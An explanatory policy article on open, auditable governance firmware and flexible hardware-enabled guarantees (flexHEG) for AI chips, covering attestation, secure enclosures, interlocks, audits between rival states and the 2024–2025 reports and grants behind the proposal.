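# Open, auditable governance firmware and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips

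## Why the owner of an AI chip would need to inspect its governance mechanism

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres; AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei design competing chips. A governance mechanism is hardware or firmware on or beside an AI chip that reports on, proves or limits what the owner does with the chip. Governments could use one, for example, to check that an exported chip has stayed in the buyer's country, to let an AI developer prove that it followed a regulation, or to let rival states check each other's compliance with a treaty.

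Chips attract this attention because advanced AI development needs many of them and few firms can make them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 over 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a reduced version for the Chinese market. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips now in use, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

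### The chip, its memory and its firmware

An accelerator can do little without other hardware. High-bandwidth memory beside the processor holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other data in use. A network interface controller, or network card, connects the accelerator to others, because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card can carry up to 800 gigabits per second and has its own programmable processors. Such cards can read the accelerator's memory directly.

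Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device's own internal processors, below the operating system. The owner of a chip chooses the operating system and the AI software, but the firmware normally comes from the manufacturer, often as a file that the owner cannot usefully read. According to Petrie and Aarne, an Nvidia GPU reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small processors that run firmware. One of them, the GPU System Processor, has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Whoever writes the firmware for that processor could therefore read a company's most valuable model or stop the chip.

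### How a chip checks its own code

Most proposals for governance mechanisms rely on five standard techniques from computer security. To illustrate all five, suppose a chipmaker has written version 7 of its firmware, which counts the computation in each training run and halts the chip when the count passes an agreed limit.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Everyone who hashes version 7 gets the same number, but changing a single bit of the file gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

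A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The chipmaker applies its private key to the hash of version 7 to produce the signature, which it publishes with the file. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

With secure boot, the chip verifies the signature on its firmware at power-on and refuses to run the file if the check fails. An owner who edits version 7 to remove the limit cannot sign the edited copy, so the chip rejects it. Many devices also store a minimum version number (rollback protection), so the owner cannot go back to version 6, which has a valid signature and no limit.

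The root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its secret keys and starts the checking of all other code. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *roots of trust*, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In the example, it is a small circuit with code that cannot be changed, and it verifies the first stage of version 7. Each stage can then hash the next one before running it. The documentation of Dasharo, an open-source firmware project, describes this procedure as a chain of trust that is "only as good as its root".

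Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it has loaded. A regulator sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip replies with that number and the hash of version 7, signed with a secret key that never leaves the root of trust. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

All five techniques establish that the chip runs a file approved by the holder of the signing key. The owner can't learn from them what else version 7 does. If the chipmaker had added a few lines of code that copy part of the memory to a network port, the hash would still match, the signature would still verify, and the attestation would still be accurate. Because the techniques protect the signer against the owner, an owner who wants protection against the signer needs another method.

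### What the mechanisms would do

The simplest proposal is proof of location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, but not exactly where. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. It was making its way through Congress in April 2026, when Chatham House published *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*.

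A governance mechanism could also report how a chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would issue signed "receipts" for their share of a computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic in AI training. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a model, their receipts would combine into one for X + Y + Z, and a further step would reduce that to the statement that the model took less than some limit L. The verifier would learn only that statement. To prove that it has not trained a larger model, a developer would have to account for the whole capacity of its data centres in this way.

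A cap on training compute goes further, since the chip itself stops training at the limit, as version 7 does in the example. A licence requirement makes all of the chip's operation conditional. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a chip that stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Petrie estimated that a firmware update could add this within a year to existing chips with fairly common security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip. Each would check separately for current authorisation, so defeating one block would not be enough to bypass the control.

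Two reports published in January 2024 brought these ideas into policy discussions. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, covers technical features that might exempt chips from US export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara and colleagues, 2025) cites the RAND paper as one sign of growing interest among policy-makers and researchers.

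CNAS's "Secure, Governable Chips" argued that much of the necessary technology already exists. Apple uses on-chip checks to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and makers of multiplayer games use a security module in the player's computer to combat cheating. The report also warned that the commercial versions are not generally built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that the leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security.

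### Two parties who distrust the same device

The party that imposes a rule must plan for an owner who has the chip, has time, and may employ very good engineers. Secure boot has a known physical weakness. An attacker can replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the replacement firmware. An owner might also reset the counter that records computation, or secretly join two clusters of chips that were supposed to be separate. Extracting the secret key would be worse, because an ordinary computer could then produce attestations that appear to come from the chip.

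How far an owner would go to cheat depends on what it risks. A company under domestic law will probably cheat only if it expects to hide it, though Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in modifications that let cars falsely pass their tests. A state may be willing to tamper openly. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) is an early outline of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposed open-source system for proving or enforcing claims about a chip's use. To guard against open tampering, its first requirement is that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip.

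The owner has the opposite fears, which become more serious the better the mechanism meets that requirement. The owner may fear espionage, because a mechanism that observes training closely enough to count its operations may also have access to the weights, data and methods, and it legitimately sends signed messages to the outside. The owner may also fear sabotage, because code that can halt one chip for exceeding a limit could halt every chip in the country during a crisis, or make chips fail occasionally in ways that look like ordinary faults. Control could also pass to someone who was not party to the agreement. Petrie and Aarne include the theft of authorisation keys among the likely attacks, and a thief with the keys to a licensing system might withhold licences as well as grant them.

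These worries already affect trade. Transformer reported that after Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, the company denied that they contained "kill switches" or backdoors.

An AI chip's governance mechanism serves somebody other than the chip's owner, so the owner has more reason to inspect it than to inspect ordinary firmware. Companies often accept closed firmware. Many Intel processors, for example, contain the Management Engine, a separate processor whose code is closed and deliberately hard to read. But a maker of ordinary firmware loses customers if they catch it spying, so its interests mostly align with theirs. CNAS insists that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or backdoors. That seems right for good designs, but the owner of a closed device cannot check whether it has one.

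### A sale between rivals

Suppose state A lets its chipmaker sell 10,000 AI chips to a rival, state B, in return for B's promise not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The chips come in sealed cases that erase the chips' keys if opened, and they run version 7 of the governance firmware, which A's chipmaker wrote and signed.

A has good reason to trust the limit. Its engineers know the design and have attacked the case themselves, and their company holds the signing key. If the seal is strong enough, A can rely on the limit without sending inspectors.

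B can verify the signature and request attestations to confirm that its chips run what A's company approved, but B never doubted that. It can also test the chips by starting a training run above the limit and checking that they stop, but no such test rules out a hidden function. Suppose the firmware also contained an instruction to shut down on receiving one particular 128-bit number. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such numbers, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need roughly 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. Disconnecting the chips from outside networks would help protect B against espionage, but it wouldn't prevent a shutdown set for a certain date, and the chips may need outside messages to renew a licence.

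B could open a case and look, but the seal exists to punish that, and A would have reason to read it as an attempt to cheat. Even if A is honest, B cannot tell its chips from a dishonest seller's, and A's assurances don't help, since a dishonest seller would give them too. A stronger seal would protect A better but would not help B check the chips. B may still buy them, because it needs them and has no better supplier, but it will be taking a risk it cannot measure.

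Even if A promises to put the same mechanism in its own chips, B still has to consider whether A's engineers deliberately left a flaw that only they know about. Such a flaw could let A exceed the limit while B stays bound by it. Petrie and Aarne therefore list the absence of intentional flaws as a design goal, separate from the absence of backdoors for surveillance or control.

Within one country, there are ways around this. A cloud provider that both the regulator and the AI company trust can report how much computation a customer uses, and a company that suspects abuse can go to court. Rival powers would need a neutral inspector, and Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust with such access. They acknowledge that states on sufficiently good terms may not need anything so elaborate. For other states, they propose using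 the device itself as the trusted third party, provided its design is fully open source and every side can audit it.

Publishing the design would give B something to read. B would still have to connect what it reads with the 10,000 objects in its data centre, and that connection has six links:

1. The agreement, in which A and B write down the limit and what the mechanism may do to enforce it.
2. The specification, which puts the agreement into exact technical terms: what counts as one training run, how the chip counts operations, which messages it may send and to whom.
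3. The source code, the human-readable program that engineers write to carry out the specification.
4. The binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source code. This is the file that the chipmaker signs.
5. The running device, which must have loaded that binary and nothing else.
6. The silicon, the physical circuits, which must match the published design. The root of trust is among them, so a chip with altered circuits could attest to the right binary while it runs another.

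## What it means for a mechanism to do only what was agreed

In the sale between rivals, state B wants to know that the governance firmware in its 10,000 chips does only what the two states agreed. That means two separate claims:

1. The device does everything agreed. If a training run passes the limit, the chip stops it, and if a regulator asks for an attestation, the chip gives a true one.
2. The device does nothing else. Whatever messages arrive, whatever the owner computes and whatever the date, the device takes no action that the agreement leaves out.

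A worries mostly about the first claim and B about the second, but if the same mechanism also goes into A's chips, each has reason to care about both claims.

The first claim comes with a list of functions, which B's engineers can test one at a time. Testing is harder for A, because the limit must also hold against an owner who is looking for a workload that evades it, but A at least knows what a failure would look like. The second claim covers every possible input, including those no tester would think to try, and a single exception makes it false.

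### Searching for a secret input

If a secret 64-bit number, rather than a 128-bit one, triggered the hidden shutdown function, there would be 2<sup>64</sup> possible numbers, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or 585 years.

Since B's 10,000 chips all run the same firmware, B could divide the work among them and finish in about three weeks if each chip ran a billion tests a second. But whoever wrote the function can easily prevent this by requiring a second 64-bit number immediately after the first, which brings B back to the infeasible 128-bit search.

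The calculation also assumes that the tester would notice when the function activated. Petrie and Aarne warn that sabotage could instead introduce subtle errors that slow the victim's work, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iran's nuclear programme. A chip that began to get one multiplication in a billion wrong would probably pass the test. A shutdown triggered by a timer needs no secret number, so testing would reveal it only if B could move the chip's clock forward.

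The best argument for letting B read the firmware is that source code makes the search much easier. The secret function has to appear in the code as a comparison between incoming data and a stored value, followed by an action. The author could hide the number by storing only its hash, but readers would still see the comparison and could ask what it was for. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, can cover every input at once.

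### Writing down what "nothing else" excludes

B can check the second claim only against a complete list of what the device may do, which a promise of "no backdoors" does not provide. Petrie and colleagues considered building permanent limits into the firmware so that no later update could add a "backdoor", a "kill switch" or a requirement for "phoning home". This would require defining those terms in a formal language, which they doubt is feasible for early versions.

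A chip that stops when its licence expires has a remote off-switch. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable kind, because an owner can block a "stop" message but cannot forge a missing licence. The same code could be an agreed function if A and B wrote the licence requirement into their agreement, or a backdoor if A added it secretly.

The list must also cover everything that leaves the device. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would hash all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, so that an inspector could check it later. They require that the operator cannot hide significant amounts of information in the traffic and that the inspector cannot extract the operator's secrets. The gateway does not deal with data that nobody can verify, such as GPU temperatures, whose digits could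 carry a hidden message. They leave that to the rules. An agreement that lets chips "report their condition" would therefore be too loose, while one that allows "one temperature reading a minute, in whole degrees" would leave much less room for hidden messages.

Even a simple limit on computation can be mistranslated from the agreement into the specification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that a threshold can refer to total computation (FLOP) or to speed (FLOP per second). A slow cluster could exceed a limit on total computation over several years without ever reaching a limit on speed. A specification can also count computation incorrectly. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one accelerator performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each device keeps only a running total, the first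 adds the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. With a limit of 4,000, the chip would stop a run that complied with the agreement. B would not have what it agreed to, even if the code followed its specification perfectly.

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, developed the original flexHEG concept. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad divides the requirement according to who must be able to trust the device, and for what:

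- The owner must be able to trust that the device will not help anyone to spy on its data covertly or to tamper with it. The guarantee against covert surveillance must hold whatever firmware updates come later.
- The governing authority must be able to trust that the device will block forbidden computations, whatever the owner tries.
- The owner must also be able to trust that the device will block nothing else, except under openly disclosed policies.

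This is clearer than "no backdoors" because it specifies which party each promise protects. It still leaves a gap, because Davidad would allow policies to include some confidential data for evaluating AI models, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass a test by knowing the questions in advance. If the chip blocked a model for failing a secret test, the owner couldn't fully check whether the policy justified the block.

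### Six terms that people confuse

Sellers and officials use several terms to suggest that a device is trustworthy, but each term covers only some of the steps from the agreement to the physical chip.

| Term | What it means | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Anyone may read the source code | The source code, and its match with the specification if that is public too | The binary, the running device and the silicon |
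| Source shown only to inspectors | Named people may read the source code, usually under conditions of secrecy | The same, but only for the inspectors and those who trust them | The binary, the running device and the silicon; for everyone else, the source code as well |
| Auditable | Outsiders have the access and information they need to examine something | Whichever links they have access to | All other links, and whether anyone has carried out an audit |
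| Reproducible | Anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same binary | The step from source code to binary | What the code does, whether the device runs it, and the silicon |
| Attested | The device has signed a statement about the code it loaded | The step from binary to running device, if the silicon is sound | What the binary does, and the silicon |
| Certified | A named body has examined one version against a standard | Whatever the standard covers | Everything else, including later versions |

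None of these terms by itself tells B whether the specification matches the agreement. The negotiators and their engineers have to check that themselves.

"Open source" normally also means that users may change the code, but secure boot would stop B from running a changed version. If inspectors can only read the code privately on A's premises and cannot take a copy home to compile, they cannot check that it matches the binary in their chips.

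Whether a device can be audited depends on its size as well as on access. Petrie and Aarne want a small, separate processor to check the rules, partly because outsiders could examine it much more easily than a whole accelerator and the maker could publish its design without giving away trade secrets. The auditor's independence also matters, because an auditor that A pays and can dismiss would not reassure B much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, makes independence a core principle, requiring that auditors be genuine third parties and that somebody manage their conflicts of interest.

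A device can be certified even when its maker publishes very little about how it works. FIPS 140 is a US standard for cryptographic hardware, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar certification process for flexHEG's processor. When they wrote in April 2025, four devices on sale had the highest rating, level 4. IBM and a company called Private Machines made these devices, and neither had published much about how they resist tampering. Such a certificate is useful evidence that a device can withstand attack, but B can't use it to check whether the firmware contains a function missing from B's agreement with A.

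B would have to combine several of these properties. If the firmware is open source, reproducible and attested, B can trace it from the source code to the running device. B would still need experts to compare the source code with the specification, and a way to check the silicon, because a hardware trojan could make all the other checks worthless. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance about a hardware component against a highly capable adversary.

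### Hard cases

Suppose A publishes all of its firmware but keeps the only signing key. B can read every line of version 7, including the lines that accept any later version signed by A, so the device could later run any firmware A chooses to sign. This is not a serious problem if B is free to keep version 7, and Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough when a device only reports on its use. For agreements that require every chip to follow the latest rules, they describe licences that name a minimum version, so that a chip eventually stops if its owner refuses the update. B would then depend on whatever A wrote next, and the published code would not satisfy the second claim. Requiring other states to sign each update too (k-of-n approval) would remove A's sole control.

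A closed device that both sides have tested for years has the opposite problem. If 10,000 chips run for five years without one unexplained shutdown, a standard statistical rule lets engineers be 95% confident that random shutdowns happen less than about three times in 50,000 chip-years. That is excellent evidence of reliability, but the rule doesn't apply to a function that A is saving for a crisis, because such a function does not strike at random. Volkswagen's cars also passed their tests, because their software could detect a test. Petrie and colleagues would still accept a well-tested system as a temporary solution if states needed one quickly, while experts from both sides reviewed the design and took sample chips apart. That seems reasonable when the alternative is no verification at all, but the years of testing are evidence only that the device is reliable, not that it lacks a hidden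 function.

An open device can satisfy both claims and still be intrusive. Suppose the agreement requires every chip to send A a full log of its training runs, and the published firmware does exactly that. The firmware has no hidden functions, but A will still learn how B trains its models. A location rule can also give one party more power than it appears to. In one version, a chip works only if it can exchange signals with an approved landmark server. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever controls the server could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its signals, even though all the code worked as agreed. They suggest making the signals anonymous and letting chips use the landmarks of several states.

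Openness constrains hidden functions, but the agreed ones may still be unfair. Being able to read the terms before signing is valuable to B, but a state that badly needs the chips may accept terms it dislikes. Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse", even though they want its design to be completely open. Their main protection is a political requirement that several major states approve every rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that a device which only verifies gives governments no new power to restrict its use. The user knows what it is being asked to prove and can refuse an illegal demand, although this protects a company only if its government respects the refusal.

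Finally, suppose B's experts audit version 7 and find nothing wrong, and A then issues version 8. The audit covers only the file with version 7's hash. Attestation will show B which version each chip is running, but not whether version 8 does only what was agreed. Tests of AI models have the same problem. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that current evaluations cannot give high confidence that nobody changed the model after it passed. B could refuse version 8 until its experts had read it, but if the update repaired a security flaw, B's chips would remain vulnerable in the meantime. Petrie and colleagues mention firmware updates every three months, which would mean four audits a year. Davidad wants policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, or up to 144 times a day. Human auditors could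 not read every policy update before it took effect, so they would have to audit the limits on what an update can change.

### How the flexHEG design goals state the requirement

Petrie and Aarne give flexHEG 25 design goals, and three of them concern trust in the device itself:

- Goal 11: there are no backdoors for secret surveillance or control.
- Goal 12: there are no intentional security flaws that would let insiders get around the guarantees.
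- Goal 13: third parties can verify that the system is operating as expected.

Goal 11 protects the owner, and goal 12 protects everyone who relies on the owner to keep its promises. Together they cover the worst breaches of "nothing else", but not all of them. For example, they don't cover an accidental error that halts a permitted training run, because it is neither a backdoor nor an intentional flaw. Other goals cover some of these errors, such as the goal that false alarms should be infrequent.

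The word "intentional" in goal 12 is hard to apply, because auditors can find a flaw in a published design without learning why it is there. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, was published with constants whose origin was not convincingly explained. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret that made the output predictable. With DES, the suspicion was partly wrong. Cryptographers later learned that its unexplained tables strengthened it against a form of attack not publicly known at the time, although its short key did leave it weak. To reduce such doubts, Aarne and Petrie propose that experts from rival states review the design together and require a justification for every choice. B's experts could then reject any constant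 that A's engineers failed to explain, without having to prove bad intent.

Without the evidence that goal 13 concerns, B would have to take A's word that the other two goals are met. "As expected" has a definite meaning only if the parties have agreed on a specification. Verification must also cover the physical chip. Petrie and Aarne say that their processor should be trustworthy to outsiders who had no part in designing or making it, but they assume that those outsiders can inspect the hardware at random.

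## The flexHEG design: guarantee processor, secure enclosure and interlock

A flexHEG adds as many as three parts to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable computer that observes the chip's work and checks it against the agreed rules. The secure enclosure is a casing that protects the chip and the guarantee processor from physical tampering. All data entering or leaving the chip must pass through the interlock, which lets the guarantee processor monitor and control that traffic.

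### How the idea changed between 2024 and 2025

In Dalrymple's original concept, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, each device would enforce on its own a ruleset that several states had agreed on. Its software would have no bugs, and no physical attack on the device would succeed. The device would report nothing to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The ruleset would also limit all later rulesets, so no update could remove these protections.

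Two documents from August 2024 turned the concept into an engineering proposal. The early memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) divided the device into four layers: a processor that decides whether a computation complies, the inputs it needs for that decision, tamper detection with a self-disabling mechanism, and a power source that keeps everything working when the chip is unplugged. It rated the individual parts between levels 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in use), and set the end of 2025 as the target for convincing prototypes. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set 18 technical objectives and assessed one possible design against each.

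The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then commissioned three longer reports, published in April 2025: an overview, a study of technical options and a study of uses in international security. Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, who wrote the overview with two others, had listed ARIA as their affiliation in the interim report. The three reports were therefore written by people who want flexHEG to succeed, although they discuss its problems frankly.

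The 2025 overview concluded that much of the original concept was infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe whether its user has malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties of AI models exactly enough for a chip to test them. Some information must therefore go to an authority. Nobody could justify fully trusting a new enclosure that had not been widely used, so inspectors would sometimes have to look at the devices, which would require a register of owners and locations. Early versions would therefore lose an advantage the memo had claimed for the design, which was that it needed no registries, geolocation or human inspections.

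Petrie and colleagues responded by widening the definition. A flexHEG must still be transparent and updatable, and its basic functions must not depend on reports to an outside party, but it no longer has to enforce anything. A device that only lets its owner prove claims about its use now counts too, and they think this version, with no forced updates, is probably closest to the spirit of the original. In the sale between rivals, it would clearly appeal to state B, because A would have no switch that could stop B's chips. A would have less protection, since it would learn of a violation only afterwards.

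### Grants and prototypes

The memo invited any funder to reuse its ideas and wording in a call for proposals, and asked interested teams to send a plan and a rough budget. Within weeks, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) offered an estimated $1 million to $4 million for flexHEG research, with prototypes due within 12 months. It also welcomed projects that would attack the designs or challenge the assumptions behind them. Grantees had to release their work as open source by default, though the fund allowed exceptions for tamper-evident parts that publication might weaken.

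The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants of $4.1 million. The investor Jaan Tallinn was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The company Earendil was to receive $1.34 million, about a third of the total, for two projects, one on security layers and one on standards. Amodo Design was to receive $1.23 million and TamperSec $461,000. Just over $1 million was for the University of Southern California, Oregon State University, and a joint project of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The fund warned that some grants might not go ahead. It described most of them only as general support, so the list does not show how much money each flexHEG component received.

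The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* page confirms that the institute took part in the round. Other donors have also shown some interest. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* covers related work, such as ways to verify how many chips a fast network connects.

The August 2024 interim report mentions a proof of concept then being built from off-the-shelf components and open-source hardware and software, at less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne referred to an existing flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution from outside the chip, and gave no test results for it. Such a device can gather evidence about what a chip is doing, but it falls far short of a sealed system that controls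 the chip's data.

### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor produces the signed receipts that B could use to prove that a training run stayed below the limit. The underlying data stay on the device, and B decides whether to hand over a receipt.

The processor could observe the run by reading the accelerator's memory, its performance counters, the instructions sent to it or the network traffic, or by measuring power use. The counters are only as reliable as the accelerator, whose design is normally secret. Power use is difficult to falsify without changing the hardware, but it reveals much less about the computation. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining independent sources, because a cheating owner would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

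The guarantee processor could also check more directly by redoing part of the work. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 streaming multiprocessors, the units that perform its arithmetic, and Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor fast enough to repeat the work of one. It could then recheck about one operation in every 192, chosen at random. An owner who misreported a single operation would nearly always escape detection, but the chance of misreporting 1,000 operations without any being sampled is (191/192)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.5%. Training a large model takes so many operations that even light sampling would expose large-scale misreporting, as long as the processor can read the true inputs and results.

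The guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, a good source of random numbers, and protection against the voltage attacks that can defeat secure boot. It should accept an update only with the required k-of-n approval. Engineers could build on open root-of-trust designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which already provide some of these functions. To guard against altered silicon, the parties could compare randomly sampled processors with the published design or run the same checks on processors from different manufacturers.

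### The secure enclosure

An owner with tools and time could cut the wires between the guarantee processor and the accelerator, or feed the processor false readings. The enclosure is meant to prevent or reveal this. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and the parties can tolerate some delay. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts immediately by erasing the secret keys, disabling the accelerator or both. Only a tamper-responsive enclosure can back a promise about future use, because the risk of an inspector finding a broken seal won't deter a state that openly abandons an agreement.

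The enclosure can detect an intrusion by continuously measuring the electrical properties of a fine conducting mesh in its walls, which change if a drill or probe breaks the mesh. Other sensors can watch for lasers, radiation or unusual temperatures, and a battery keeps them running when the chip has no outside power. The enclosure could also derive its secret key from the mesh's physical properties, a technique called a physically unclonable function, so that damage to the wall would destroy the key. This needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

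Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator after an intrusion. Capacitors, which designers could add to existing boards, could send an excessive voltage through it. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could disable thousands or millions of circuits, but only if the chipmaker had built them in. Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the chip's surface. B would want assurance that A could not trigger any of these remotely. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message to the processor could set it off.

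Heat makes the enclosure harder to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, much more than the small cryptographic devices that such enclosures have protected until now. In a calculation for a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres, the interim report by Petrie and colleagues considers a copper wall two centimetres thick. The temperature difference across the wall is the power times the thickness, divided by the area times copper's conductivity:

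700 × 0.02 / (0.00082 × 401) ≈ 43 °C

With the outside at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 63 °C, which a GPU can tolerate. The calculation leaves out the thermal resistance at the joints between chip, wall and cooler, so it shows the idea is plausible but not that a finished design would work. Alternatively, liquid could circulate inside the enclosure and pass the heat to a second cooling circuit at the wall.

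Designers must also choose how much to enclose. A box around a whole rack needs less adaptation to each type of chip. But an attacker who opens it gets every accelerator inside, and one failed component may force the owner to open it. Such failures are common. Meta had 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, and it attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. A sealed rack would need spare accelerators to keep running after a few failed.

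In the August 2024 assessment, it was unclear whether state attackers could defeat the best existing enclosures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne judged that they probably could, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters more for some attacks than others. An attacker who wants to steal one model may need to open only one enclosure, but a state that wants to break a limit on large training runs has to open thousands without destroying too many chips. The enclosure could therefore be good enough for A to rely on the computation limit and still too weak to protect either side's most valuable secrets.

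### The interlock

A guarantee processor that sits beside an accelerator may receive false readings. The interlock addresses this by sitting on the only data path into and out of the accelerator. It can then treat the accelerator as a black box, without relying on the chip to report what it received or sent. The interlock can also halt a forbidden run by blocking traffic, without destroying any hardware.

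Encryption extends this control to a whole cluster. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its chip's declared recipients, generates a new session key and sends it to them encrypted. Only those recipients can read the data the chip sends, so the operator cannot secretly add another chip to the job.

How devices look up keys affects B's privacy. In one version, each device uses a locally stored table. In another, it requests approval from an outside governance system, which returns the keys with its approval. An authority running that system would learn the layout of every cluster in advance and could refuse to approve it. In both versions, each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into one recipient can read that sender's traffic and may be able to forge it.

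Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing power needed to encrypt so much data for an Nvidia H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple integer operations per second. They allow about 50 operations per byte to encrypt the data and 25 to authenticate it, or 75 in total.

| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Operations per second | Share of the H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between nearby GPUs | 900 gigabytes | 6.75 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3.4% |
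| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 2.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 11.4% |
| PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 9.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.48% |

Petrie and Aarne round the results to 3% for NVLink, 11% for memory and 0.5% for PCIe. Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the 3,000 gigabytes from the memory calculation, which would give 11%, but 0.5% is correct for the 128 gigabytes they state elsewhere. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might reduce the overhead. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1–2%, or 5% to satisfy a regulation. By that rough standard, developers would normally accept PCIe encryption and would accept NVLink encryption under a regulation, while encrypting all memory traffic would need strong political support.

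The interlock could also protect B against the accelerator itself, whose design would stay closed. It might block a secret message meant to trigger a hidden function in the accelerator, and it could stop data from leaving by an unauthorised route. It could not stop a hidden function that shut the accelerator down on a certain date or made it miscalculate occasionally. An open guarantee processor lets B check the governance mechanism, but B would still have to trust A's chipmaker for the rest of the chip, as it does when it buys an ordinary GPU.

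### Four ways to add the parts

The more deeply engineers build these functions into an accelerator, the harder it is to remove them, and the longer everyone has to wait.

| Method | What changes | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The chipmaker builds flexHEG circuits into the accelerator or its circuit board | Attackers have difficulty reaching signals inside the chip | It takes years, needs the chipmaker's help and does nothing for existing chips |
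| Retrofitted hardware | Somebody adds a separate part to a finished server or replaces one | It works with existing chips and needs less help from their maker | An attacker can detach it more easily or divert chips before anyone adds it |
| Firmware | The manufacturer issues new code for processors already on the accelerator | It is quick and has direct access to the chip's activity | It depends on existing security, and auditors can hardly check code on a closed chip |
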